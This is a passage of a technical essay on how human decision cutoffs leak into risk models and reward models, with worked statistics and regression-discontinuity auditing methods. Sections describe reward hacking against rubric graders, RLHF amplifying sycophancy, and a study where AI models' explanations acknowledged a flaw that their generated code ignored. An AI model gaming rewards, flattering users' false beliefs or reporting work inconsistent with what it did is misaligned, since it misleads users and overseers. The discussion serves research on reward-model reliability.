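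Their explanation starts from the fact that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually has a catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, so among tested patients a normal ECG can go with a high rate of disease. Let $\pi$ be the share of all patients who have disease that the ECG cannot show. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that doctors test a patient with ECG $x$ who has such disease, and $b(x)$ the chance that they test one who does not. Among tested patients, the odds of having the hidden disease are

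$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

In the most extreme version of their simulation, $a/b$ is about 6 for the most normal ECG and 1 for the most alarming one. When hidden disease makes up 70% of all disease, about 75% of tested patients with the most normal ECG are ill, compared with 56% of those with the most alarming one. Among untested patients, the figures are about 14% and 56%. A model that learned the risks of tested patients perfectly would therefore wrongly rank untested patients with the most normal ECG as more likely to be ill than those with the most alarming one.

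The same formula shows how a testing cutoff affects the labels. If doctors test everyone above some value, but below it test only patients who worry them for another reason, $a/b$ drops abruptly to 1 at the cutoff and the recorded disease rate drops with it. The fall in cancer diagnoses among screened women at age 40 fits this pattern.

The comparison between catheterised and untested patients is confounded, because the outcome differs as well as the patients. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models on specific diagnoses, using records from a hospital in Chongqing, and tested them on the same untested patients. Models trained to detect three kinds of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, scored 0.310. The change of outcome alone seems unlikely to produce that difference, so their explanation is probably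 at least partly right.

### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts now ask language models to write the code for risk models, which leaves the language model to choose what the risk model predicts. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for decision dependency in this task. They evaluated six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset, showed ten rows of it and asked for Python code and an explanation. The settings were the child-welfare hotline, a healthcare programme for patients with complex needs, and a job-training scheme. Each request had seven versions, ranging from no hint to full instructions, and each model answered every version 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses.

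The code passed if it used an accepted method for estimating what would happen without the intervention. Another language model did the scoring. On this measure it agreed with one of the researchers in 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models. The table gives the results for requests without a hint. (Eleven child-welfare responses from earlier models declined the task, and the count leaves them out.)

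| Setting | Earlier models: code passed | Newer models: code passed | Newer models: prose acknowledged the problem, code ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 | 86 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| Employment | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 | 21 of 150 |

The newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 34 successful child-welfare programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote none, though it acknowledged the problem in 28 of its 30 explanations. Of the 86 mismatched child-welfare responses, 63 warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. These warnings let an analyst fix the code, but anyone who runs it without reading them still gets the flawed model.

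Some of these failures matter more than others. By the observed-risk formula, the error from ignoring an intervention is $p(r_1 - r_0)$, so it is small when few people receive the intervention. Healthcare has the worst success rate in the table, but the mistake would usually matter least there because only about 0.9% of the records were of patients in the programme. In the synthetic child-welfare data, staff investigated about half of the cases, and investigation cut the average risk of another call from 30% to 10%. A model trained on all of those records would estimate the average risk at about 20%, which is a third lower than the 30% risk without investigation that staff would need to know when deciding which cases to leave alone. The high success rate in employment may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset, which is well known in research on cause and effect.

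A language model could also read the no-hint request literally. In child welfare, the request was for a model of repeat calls that would "inform future screening decisions", and a language model could treat predicting repeat calls as the whole task. Adding a few plain sentences about how staff would use the predictions and how screening might protect children changed the result. With that context, or its equivalent in the other settings, the newer models' code passed in 448 of 450 responses, and the earlier models' code passed in 51% to 57%, depending on the setting. The newer models could evidently write the right code, but often didn't unless the request included such context.

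Zhang and Coston did not run the code or look for cutoffs, so their experiment measures how often generated code would leave an inherited threshold in place, not how often one occurred. Even code that passes their check is sound only if treated and untreated cases are comparable. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models did so in all 450 programs, but only 95 of the responses named any assumption behind the method.

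## How ratings and comparisons pass a cutoff to a reward model

In preference data, the rater's choice is itself the label, so a jump in what raters choose is also a jump in what the reward model learns to predict. A treatment cutoff, by contrast, reaches a model of outcomes only if the treatment changes the outcome. The cutoff in preference data can come from the rating instructions, a rater's own rule, the boundaries between points on a rating scale, or the way a developer converts scores into training labels. Developers have published numerical cutoffs from their instructions and score conversions, but raters' private rules are harder to document because developers seldom know why a rater chose one answer over another.

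### Written instructions and private rules

Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, score two responses on five five-point scales and then record how strongly they prefer one. Under the written guidelines, they skip any prompt that requires a response of more than 2,000 words. This cutoff removes cases rather than lowering ratings, much as refusing a loan leaves no record of whether the applicant would have repaid it. A reward model trained on the dataset therefore has little evidence about very long answers.

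Rubrics put cutoffs directly into the reward. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a grader, often another language model, checks each response against it during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the example "Lists at least three symptoms of X." An answer with two symptoms fails, an answer with three passes, and a fourth symptom adds nothing to the score. Criteria that call for a list of items carry 17.9% of the rubric weight in that paper, although some may not specify a number. The graders sometimes accepted fewer items than a criterion required, so the cutoff in use can be lower than the written one, as in the hospitals that scanned patients with D-dimer values under the guideline's 500.

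Often there is no written cutoff. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic, when collecting an early preference dataset, largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often leave the criteria open, especially when the raters are experts, and that even experts can judge citations lazily. A rater in a hurry might decide that a well-researched answer has at least three sources and mark down anything with fewer.

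Several groups have measured how citations affect raters' choices, but their methods would not reveal a cutoff. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects users' votes on answers from models with web search, found that users favour answers with more sources, with a coefficient of 0.209 in its preference model. *SciArena* (2025), where the voters are researchers, found a much weaker effect. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for answer length, source diversity and other factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. The effect of citations may have turned negative partly because of the adjustment for diversity, since answers with more citations tend to draw on more sources.

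These analyses assume that each additional citation has the same effect. If raters wanted three sources but found further ones distracting, their approval would jump at three and then decline gradually. These effects would partly cancel, so the fitted slope could be positive, negative or close to zero. Hou and colleagues list the straight-line assumption among their limitations and note that raters may prefer longer answers only up to a point.

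### From scores to training labels

Many datasets record how much better one response is, not only which is better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model this with thresholds. Let $s$ be the reward difference between two responses, and let $\zeta_k$ be the boundary between category $k$ and the next one up, for example between "slightly better" and "better". The probability that the rater picks category $k$ or a lower one is

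$$P(\text{category} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_k - s)}}$$

Such a boundary is a cutoff on overall quality, so it need not produce a jump in any single input, just as the invented surgical rule produced none at any age. But the boundary does affect how much a small difference counts in training. One common method assigns a fixed probability to each category, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest preference to the weakest. The best-fitting reward gaps are then 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If a rater hesitates between the top two categories, the choice changes the target gap by 1.2 points, however slight the difference seems to the rater. For its language model Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four similar categories, also chosen by hand.

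Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries from the data, and their models predict the category a rater chose to within one level about 85% of the time. But the method fits one set of boundaries for all raters, so it cannot show that one rater says "significantly better" where another says "better".

A developer can also impose a cutoff after collecting the ratings. *KTO* (2024) introduces a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, and suggests that the simplest way to use numerical ratings is to call scores above some threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) applies a stricter version. It keeps a response only if three evaluator scores agree closely and either the lowest is at least 7, which makes the response desirable, or the highest is at most 4, which makes it undesirable. Only 3.45% of candidates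 meet these conditions. The desirable responses average 9.23 and the undesirable ones 2.42, so most are far from the cutoffs, but training treats a response scored 7 the same as one scored 10.

This conversion can turn a one-point deduction into exclusion from the desirable set, and because the lowest score decides, one evaluator's private rule is enough to cause it. Suppose an evaluator takes off a point for fewer than three sources. A two-source answer that would have scored 7 now scores 6 and is excluded, while an equally good three-source answer stays in.

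*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses an even sharper conversion. A criterion score below 0.5 counts as a failure, and one failed essential criterion sets the whole content reward to zero. This rule is reasonable in that good style should not make up for a missing essential fact, but it also means that a response loses its entire content reward when its score on one essential criterion slips from 0.50 to 0.49. If the grader's score for that criterion depends mainly on a count, the reward jumps at a particular count.

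### Estimating a step from comparisons

If $P$ is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula rearranges so that the log-odds, $\ln \frac{P}{1-P}$, equal the reward difference $r_A - r_B$. Suppose that raters follow the three-source rule. The reward of an answer with $n$ sources is then

$$r = q + s(n) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[n \ge 3]$$

where $q$ covers all its other qualities, $s(n)$ is the smooth effect of more sources, and $\delta$ is the step. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[n \ge 3]$ equals 1 for three or more sources and 0 otherwise.

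Take pairs of answers that differ by one source. In an invented dataset, raters choose the answer with more sources 52% of the time when both answers are on the same side of the cutoff, as with three against four. They choose it 67% of the time when the pair straddles the cutoff, as with two against three. The log-odds are $\ln(52/48) \approx 0.08$ and $\ln(67/33) \approx 0.71$. The same-side pairs measure only the smooth effect, and the straddling pairs measure the smooth effect plus the step, so

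$$\delta \approx 0.71 - 0.08 = 0.63$$

With 400 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.91.

The subtraction assumes that going from two sources to three has the same smooth effect as adding one source elsewhere. An analyst can check whether comparisons of one source against two, three against four, and four against five all split about 52 to 48. Even if they do, a real gain in quality from the third source would look like a rater's rule, because sources come in whole numbers and the closest pair across the cutoff still differs by one source. Length is easier to study because an analyst can compare answers of 299 and 301 words on either side of a 300-word cutoff.

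The calculation also assumes that the answers are otherwise balanced. If a model that cites three sources also tends to check its facts, $\delta$ includes the value of the checking. The same problem arises when treated and untreated patients differ in ways that the records do not show.

A reward model that fits the choices well should learn a similar gap. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. Agreeing answers then receive a higher average reward than correcting answers exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The proof works for any yes-or-no feature, including "has at least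 three sources".

Answers can win most of their comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose answers with three or more sources win 60% of the time in 90% of matchups, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where some of the sources are fake. They win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so their average reward is lower. An overall win rate can therefore fail to show both a step that helps most answers and a severe penalty for a few.

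The learned step also measures how often answers win, not how much better they are. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, show how far the two can differ. They started with a language model that accurately predicted the results of a simulated robot push, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points in the probability of a hazard. A truthful judge then compared possible results and picked whichever was closer to what had happened. Bradley–Terry training on these verdicts moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto results that never occurred in the simulated cases, because a result could win just by resembling the true one. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that took the judge's rule into account caused no such shift. This was one small task, and the model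 was predicting events instead of scoring answers. But the shift came from a mismatch between the formula and the judge's rule, and developers who train reward models rarely know their raters' rules.

### How training amplifies a step

Reinforcement learning turns this step into a much larger change in what the language model writes. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, with weight $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal solution, here with their $\beta$ inverted to match this definition. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$, the optimum is

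$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The model's odds of writing answer A instead of answer B are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. For a reward step of 0.63 and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{6.3}$, or about 545. The same step multiplies a rater's odds of choosing A by only $e^{0.63}$, or about 1.9, so a modest preference among raters becomes close to an absolute rule in the model.

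The table applies this formula to an invented starting model that usually cites one or two sources. The middle column includes only the smooth effect of 0.08 points per source, and the last column adds the step.

| Sources in answer | Starting model | After training, smooth effect only | After training, smooth effect and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% | 42% |
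| 4 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% | 21% |

Answers with fewer than three sources almost disappear, even when one source was enough. Here the answers spread out above the cutoff because each extra source still raises the reward a little. Responses pile up just past a cutoff when crossing it raises the reward but going further does not. If each extra source lowered the reward by 0.08 points instead, 82% of the answers would have exactly three.

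The multiplier depends heavily on the penalty. It is about 23 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 1.9 at $\beta = 1$. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a neural reward model may smooth out the step. The effect also depends on how often the starting model cites three sources. A model that always does so cannot do so more often, but one that does so in 0.1% of answers would, with the step alone and $\beta = 0.1$, end up doing so in about 35%.

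Experiments support the mechanism for features other than cutoffs. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user stated a wrong belief, and used public reward models to score 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

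Training can amplify a preference that appears in only a minority of the comparisons. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset in which most pairs differed in whether the answer was correct. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained against the resulting reward at first got better at the task, then worse. In the 20% version, it hedged so much that one answer to a riddle had "possibly" in nearly every phrase. Even the 10% version eventually hurt performance. If a tenth of the comparisons in a real dataset reflected a cutoff on length or sources, the other nine-tenths might not outweigh it.

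### Raters with different cutoffs

Suppose that instead of sharing one cutoff, raters fall into five equally large groups that require at least two, three, four, five and six sources respectively. Each group prefers the answer with more sources 67% of the time when the pair straddles its cutoff and 52% of the time otherwise. When all the raters compare an answer that has two sources with one that has three, the pair straddles only one group's cutoff, so the answer with three sources wins 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 52% = 55% of the time. The result is the same for every other neighbouring pair from one to six sources.

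An auditor who pooled the raters would find equal log-odds of 0.20 at every count and conclude that $\delta$ was zero, even though every rater follows a sharp rule. Pooling merges the steps into a slope of 0.20 per source up to six sources and 0.08 after that. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on this slope multiplies the odds of an answer by about seven for each additional source up to the sixth, so the trained model adds sources without any visible cutoff to explain why. Separating the comparisons by rater would reveal the steps, but only if the dataset identifies the raters and each rater judged enough pairs near the cutoff.

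Differing cutoffs are an advantage for some purposes. *Two is better than one* (2026) studies platforms that collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and want to rank items correctly. When each rating can have its own scale, the best scales are sharp cutoffs at different levels of quality. For four ratings, with quality measured from 0 to 1, the best cutoffs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The number of positive ratings then rises in small steps as quality rises, which separates good items from mediocre ones better than four identical cutoffs would. However, this variety also makes an individual rater's cutoff harder to find.

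Majority voting can undo the blurring. If one rater from each of the five groups labels every answer acceptable or not, and each applies the source rule strictly, the share who approve rises by a fifth with each source from two to six. But the majority label changes to acceptable at four sources, the middle rater's cutoff. A developer would get a slope from these ratings by training on averages, but a jump by training on majority labels. If all raters had to approve, as with the minimum score in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the jump would be at six, the strictest rater's cutoff.

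### What ratings measure

Three recent papers examine how far preference data can be trusted. None plots ratings against a running variable or tests for a jump, so they provide only indirect evidence about cutoffs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. They counted how often the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent in 56% of pairs, which fits the overall 20% only if a minority of more consistent raters supplied most of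 the pairs.

Such inconsistency would make a cutoff harder to see. If a fifth of the comparisons in the three-source example were decided at random, the splits would narrow to about 64–36 and 52–48, and the estimated step would fall from 0.63 to 0.49. But some errors are systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the others, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

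Filtering out inconsistent raters would not remove private rules and could make them more prominent, because a rater who always demands three sources passes any consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is perfectly consistent. Only other methods, such as interviews or comparisons between groups of raters, can reveal the difference in interpretation.

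Viswanathan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon champion. One widely used reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. That put Farah below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8. Four reward models ranked good answers clearly above bad ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but they gave two equally good answers nearly equal scores (within 10% of the score range for that prompt) only 35% to 45% of the time.

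The researchers call this oversensitivity, and an inherited threshold would be one form of it, since answers with two and three sources can be equally good. But the tennis scores differ for reasons that have nothing to do with a number, perhaps how famous the players are. The test shows that reward models respond to differences that should not matter, without identifying which ones. (The paper's remedy, making the rewards coarser, belongs with the other corrections discussed later.)

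Buyl and colleagues measured how much freedom raters have and how they use it. They took 21 general principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each one. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, they counted choosing the other as arbitrary. Human raters made arbitrary choices in 28.9% of such cases in a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic, and in 14.4% of cases in a safety dataset from Peking University. These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so a human who disagreed with it for a good reason would also count as arbitrary. When GPT-4o acted as the rater, it contradicted its own verdicts less than 1% of the time.

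Reward models trained on the same data went against the principles at similar rates, about 22% and 23% in the Anthropic dataset and 13% to 14% in the other. Random slips by raters are hard for a model to learn, so some of the human departures probably follow a pattern that the reward models learned, though some of the models' departures must be ordinary error. That pattern could include a private rule about length or sources. Buyl and colleagues mention "maximize output length" as a principle that anyone could check by counting characters, but they did not include it among the 21 they tested. That check would show whether raters prefer the longer answer, but not whether their preference changes at a particular length.

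## Regression discontinuity when the suspected cutoff is known

To find out whether raters' opinions change at 300 words, an analyst estimates their choices just below and just above that length and takes the difference. Regression discontinuity does this for any curve and any cutoff the analyst can name in advance. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to estimate the effects of treatments given only to people above a threshold. The same steps can measure a jump in a model's score.

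Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, stress that the rule should exist before the study and that researchers should be able to verify it. A guideline value, such as a QRISK score of 20 for statins, meets this condition. An informal cutoff such as the 80th birthday does not quite meet it, so an auditor should write the value down before looking at the outcomes. Anyone who picks the largest step in a plot and then tests it will find too many "significant" cutoffs. (Unknown cutoffs need other methods, which a later section covers.)

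### Estimating the jump

The analyst first fixes the running variable and the cutoff, which is 100 in the worked example of the blood test. The analyst then chooses the bandwidth $h$, the distance from the cutoff within which cases are included, and fits two straight lines. One is fitted to the cases between $100-h$ and 100 and the other to those between 100 and $100+h$, usually with more weight on cases nearer the cutoff. The estimated jump is the vertical gap between the two lines at 100.

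Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff matters because patients above it also have higher values of the running variable than patients below it. In the worked example, doctors treat 30% of patients below 100 and 80% above it, and untreated risk rises by two percentage points for every ten units. With a bandwidth of 10 and patients spread evenly, the death rate averages 16.7% below the cutoff and 14.3% above it, a difference of −2.4 points. The true jump at the cutoff is −4.0 points. Comparing averages misses about two fifths of it because patients above the cutoff average ten units higher, which raises their untreated risk. The gap between the two fitted lines at the cutoff is the full −4.0 points.

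A straight line fits a curve well only over a short distance, but a narrow bandwidth leaves few cases. Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. Cattaneo and Titiunik discourage choosing the bandwidth by hand, because results are sensitive to it and an analyst could try several and report the most striking result.

The statin study shows how an analyst who runs only one version of an analysis could wrongly report that a drug is harmful. Scott and colleagues found no effect of statins on liver disease in most of their analyses, but one version, with a narrower bandwidth and fitted curves, suggested that statins raised the risk by 6.4 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 12.2). That result is almost certainly an artefact, because only 0.3% of the patients developed liver disease.

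The last step is the confidence interval. The bandwidth that minimises error still allows some bias from fitting straight lines to a curve, and an ordinary 95% interval ignores that bias. Cattaneo and Titiunik estimate that such an interval would contain the true jump only about 80% of the time. The usual remedy is a robust bias-corrected interval:

$$(\hat\tau - \hat B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V + \hat W}$$

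Here $\hat\tau$ is the estimated jump, $\hat B$ the estimated bias, $\hat V$ the usual variance, and $\hat W$ the extra variance from estimating the bias.

### Sharp and fuzzy designs

In a sharp design, everyone above the cutoff gets the treatment and nobody below it does. With $Y$ for the outcome and $X$ for the running variable, the effect of treatment at the cutoff is

$$\tau_{\text{sharp}} = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

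This holds under the continuity assumption. The untreated risk $r_0(x)$ and the treated risk $r_1(x)$ from the outcome example must both be continuous at $c$, so that the outcome would not jump there without a change in treatment. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the untreated risk of treated patients is unobserved. The checks below can only make it more or less believable.

Most medical cutoffs are fuzzy, because crossing them changes the treatment probability by less than one. The effect is then the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in treatment:

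$$\tau_{\text{fuzzy}} = \frac{\text{jump in } Y}{\text{jump in treatment probability}} = \frac{-0.040}{0.80 - 0.30} = -0.08$$

The result matches the example's assumed effect, $r_1 - r_0 = 0.12 - 0.20$. An analyst can therefore recover the treatment effect from the two jumps without knowing either risk.

The fuzzy formula also assumes that crossing the cutoff affects the outcome only through the treatment, and that no patient is treated only because their value is on the side where treatment is less likely. The estimate then applies to patients whose treatment depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

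Regression discontinuity does not require treated and untreated patients to be alike, which is a large advantage over comparing them directly. In the earlier variant with hidden severity, where a direct comparison made a helpful treatment look harmful, the overall death rate fell by 3.6 percentage points at the cutoff. Dividing by the 0.50 jump in the probability of treatment gives −7.2 points. This is the correct average effect for the patients who gained treatment. Two fifths of them were severe cases (effect −12 points) and three fifths were mild (−4 points). The method works because severity, though unrecorded, does not jump at a blood value of 100.

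### An audit in three places

An auditor can test whether a model has inherited a threshold by estimating the jumps in human decisions, in outcomes or labels, and in the model's score at the same cutoff. In the worked example, these jumps would be +0.50, −0.040 and, for a model that fits the records well, also −0.040. The table gives the most likely explanation for each informative combination.

| Decisions | Outcomes or labels | Model's score | Likeliest explanation |
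|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Jump | Jump | An inherited threshold, if the sizes fit together |
| Jump | Jump | No jump | The model smoothed over a jump in its training data |
| Jump | None found | No jump | Treatment matters little at this point, or there are too few cases |
| Jump | None found | Jump | The outcome jump is too small for the audit to detect, or the model learned the decisions |
| No jump | Jump | Jump | An unrecorded decision, another rule or a change in recording |
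| No jump | None found | Jump | The way the developer built the model, chance, or data outside the audit |

The sizes of the jumps are as informative as their pattern. Dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in decisions should give a plausible treatment effect, ideally one close to what trials have found. The bypass figures fail this test because mortality at the 80th birthday rose by more than surgery fell. A model that reproduced the whole jump in deaths would have inherited either chance variation or the effect of something besides the surgeons' cutoff.

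In the second row, a smooth model would remove the jump but would not necessarily be safer, because it would still underestimate these patients' risk without treatment. Near the cutoff, it would predict a risk of about 15.6% on both sides. The recorded risk there is 17.6% below and 13.6% above, and the untreated risk is 20%.

A jump that appears in the model but not in the data can have several causes. Developers often sort a variable such as age into bands before training. If risk rises smoothly by half a percentage point per year of age, a model given only the bands "70 to 79" and "80 to 89" will put a five-point jump at 80, because the average ages of the bands are ten years apart. A decision tree can also place a split at 80 because of a few unusual deaths. Retraining on random resamples of the records would show whether the split recurs. The jump may also come from records the auditor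 doesn't have, such as those from another hospital or from years when a since-abandoned guideline applied.

The jump may also come from another input. If a hospital assesses every patient aged 80 or over for frailty, the model's average score can jump at 80 even though the model responds smoothly to age itself. A plot of average scores against age cannot distinguish the two causes. They can be distinguished by changing one patient's age while holding every other input fixed, as later sections explain.

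For a reward model, the first two places are the same because the rater's choice is the label. An auditor would compare the jump in choices at 300 words with the jump in reward scores. A jump in the scores alone would suggest that the reward model acquired it elsewhere, perhaps from the language model it was built on. The published applications discussed here come from medicine, education and social policy, so using regression discontinuity on preference data remains a proposal.

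### How many cases an audit needs

"None found" is a weak result in small samples. Suppose the worked example has 2,000 patients on each side of the cutoff, close enough for the trend in risk to be negligible. Comparing the two death rates, 17.6% and 13.6%, gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.176 \times 0.824}{2000} + \frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{2000}} \approx 0.0115$$

The jump of 0.040 is then about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is convincing. But the analyst does not know that the trend is negligible, so they have to fit a line on each side, which roughly doubles the standard error to 0.023. The jump is then only about 1.75 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. An audit of this size has only about 42% power to detect a real jump of four percentage points. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 5,150 patients on each side.

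*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) derives the doubling for two straight lines and an evenly spread running variable. Under those conditions, a regression discontinuity has four times the variance of a randomised experiment with the same number of cases, and therefore twice the standard error. The variance is larger because every treated case has a higher value of the running variable than every untreated one, whereas the two groups in an experiment have similar values. This makes the effect of treatment harder to separate from the effect of the running variable. If the running variable follows a bell curve centred on the cutoff, the variance is 2.75 times that of the experiment, and the worked example would reach about 2.1 standard errors.

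The three places in the audit require very different numbers of cases. The table uses the same 4,000 patients, and its last row assumes that the model's scores for patients with the same blood value have a standard deviation of eight percentage points.

| Quantity | Jump | Standard error, two fitted lines | Jump divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | +0.50 | 0.027 | 18 |
| Deaths | −0.040 | 0.023 | 1.75 |
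| Model's score | −0.040 | 0.005 | 8 |

A jump in deaths is the hardest to detect because each patient either lives or dies, while the model gives every patient a graded score. An auditor could therefore find clear jumps in decisions and scores but none in outcomes, even though the model learned its jump from outcomes in a much larger training set. This pattern, the fourth row of the earlier table, will probably be common.

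Weak informal cutoffs make effects on outcomes much harder to detect. Even if bypass surgery had the large benefit supposed earlier, the drop in surgery at age 80 would change mortality by only 0.17 percentage points, and detecting that change with 80% power would take about 3.2 million patients on each side of the cutoff.

Fuzzy estimates therefore have wide intervals. Scott and colleagues had data on 11,758 patients in practices that tended to follow the statin guideline, and 2.4% of these patients died. Their regression discontinuity put the effect of statins on mortality at −3.6 percentage points, with an interval from −10.1 to +2.8. An ordinary regression on the same patients gave −1.7, with an interval less than a seventh as wide, but it is open to bias if the patients who received statins differed from those who did not in unrecorded ways.

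These calculations treat every case as independent. But the same doctor's habits affect all of that doctor's patients, so 4,000 patients of 20 doctors provide less information than 4,000 patients who each have a different doctor. Analysts usually account for this by clustering, which means calculating the standard error from the variation between groups. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with Clustered Data* (2026) cites a survey in which about 80% of articles did this, although formal results on when it works remain limited.

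A hospital that can still influence decisions can also use what Owen and Varian call a tie-breaker design, in which it decides the clearest cases as usual but randomises treatment for those near the cutoff. Randomising the middle third of cases makes the estimate about 1.6 times as efficient as a pure cutoff, so the hospital needs roughly two fifths fewer cases for the same precision.

### Cases pushed across the line

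The comparison fails if people can choose their side of the cutoff. A family doctor who wants to prescribe a statin could round a patient's QRISK score up from 19.8 to 20, and patients whose scores are rounded up may differ from those whose scores are not. Such rounding would leave too few scores just under 20 and too many just over it. McCrary's 2008 density test estimates how common each value is on both sides and tests whether the two estimates are equal at the cutoff. Scott and colleagues found no sign of a gap (p = 0.47).

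A simpler version counts the cases on each side of the cutoff within a narrow window and tests whether chance could explain the imbalance. In the bypass study, this binomial test would decisively reject an even split. Patients can't change their birthdays, so the imbalance more likely comes from a change in who gets admitted or diagnosed, or from how the researchers assembled the sample.

Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that a smooth density is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid design. If doctors move as many patients up across the cutoff as down, the counts on either side stay even, but the two groups become different. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the density test to rules that use several running variables, such as one that treats patients who are over a certain age and above a certain blood value.

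The density test could also be useful for preference data. A language model trained on a reward that drops at 300 words will tend to write answers just under 300. If a developer then collects new ratings of that model's answers, the lengths will bunch below the cutoff, and the answers on either side will differ in how much the model compressed them. The first round of ratings, on answers from a model without that training, would give a cleaner estimate.

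When cases do cross the line, discarding the study is not the only option. Singh and Stewart (2025), in *Placebo Discontinuity Design*, use an example from schools that must split a year group into two classes once enrolment exceeds 40. Capable heads may recruit a 41st pupil to get the smaller classes, so schools just above the cutoff would have better results anyway. The pupils' test scores from the previous year cannot depend on this year's class size. If those scores also jump at 40, the jump reflects the heads' ability. The corrected estimate is

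$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_Y - \hat\gamma\,\hat\tau_W$$

where $\hat\tau_Y$ is the jump in this year's scores, $\hat\tau_W$ the jump in last year's, and $\hat\gamma$ a weight that translates one into the other. If this year's scores jump by 5 points, last year's by 2 and the weight is 1, the smaller class accounts for 3 points.

Estimating the weight requires a second variable that affects enrolment but does not directly affect test scores. Singh and Stewart use the number of pupils whose birth dates would let them move between year groups. The method also assumes that last year's scores reflect the same hidden ability that affects this year's, and that head teachers cannot control enrolment perfectly. Few hospital or preference datasets will contain convincing equivalents of both variables, but an auditor who has them can correct for the manipulation as well as detect it.

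### Other changes at the same cutoff

A covariate balance check repeats the estimation but replaces the outcome with a characteristic fixed before the decision, such as sex or previous illness. A jump at the cutoff means the patients on the two sides were already different. Scott and colleagues plotted sex, age, earlier cholesterol, length of follow-up and reasons to avoid statins, and saw no break at 20. A null result in a small sample is weak evidence here too. Cattaneo and Titiunik suggest concluding that the groups are similar only if the data rule out a meaningful difference.

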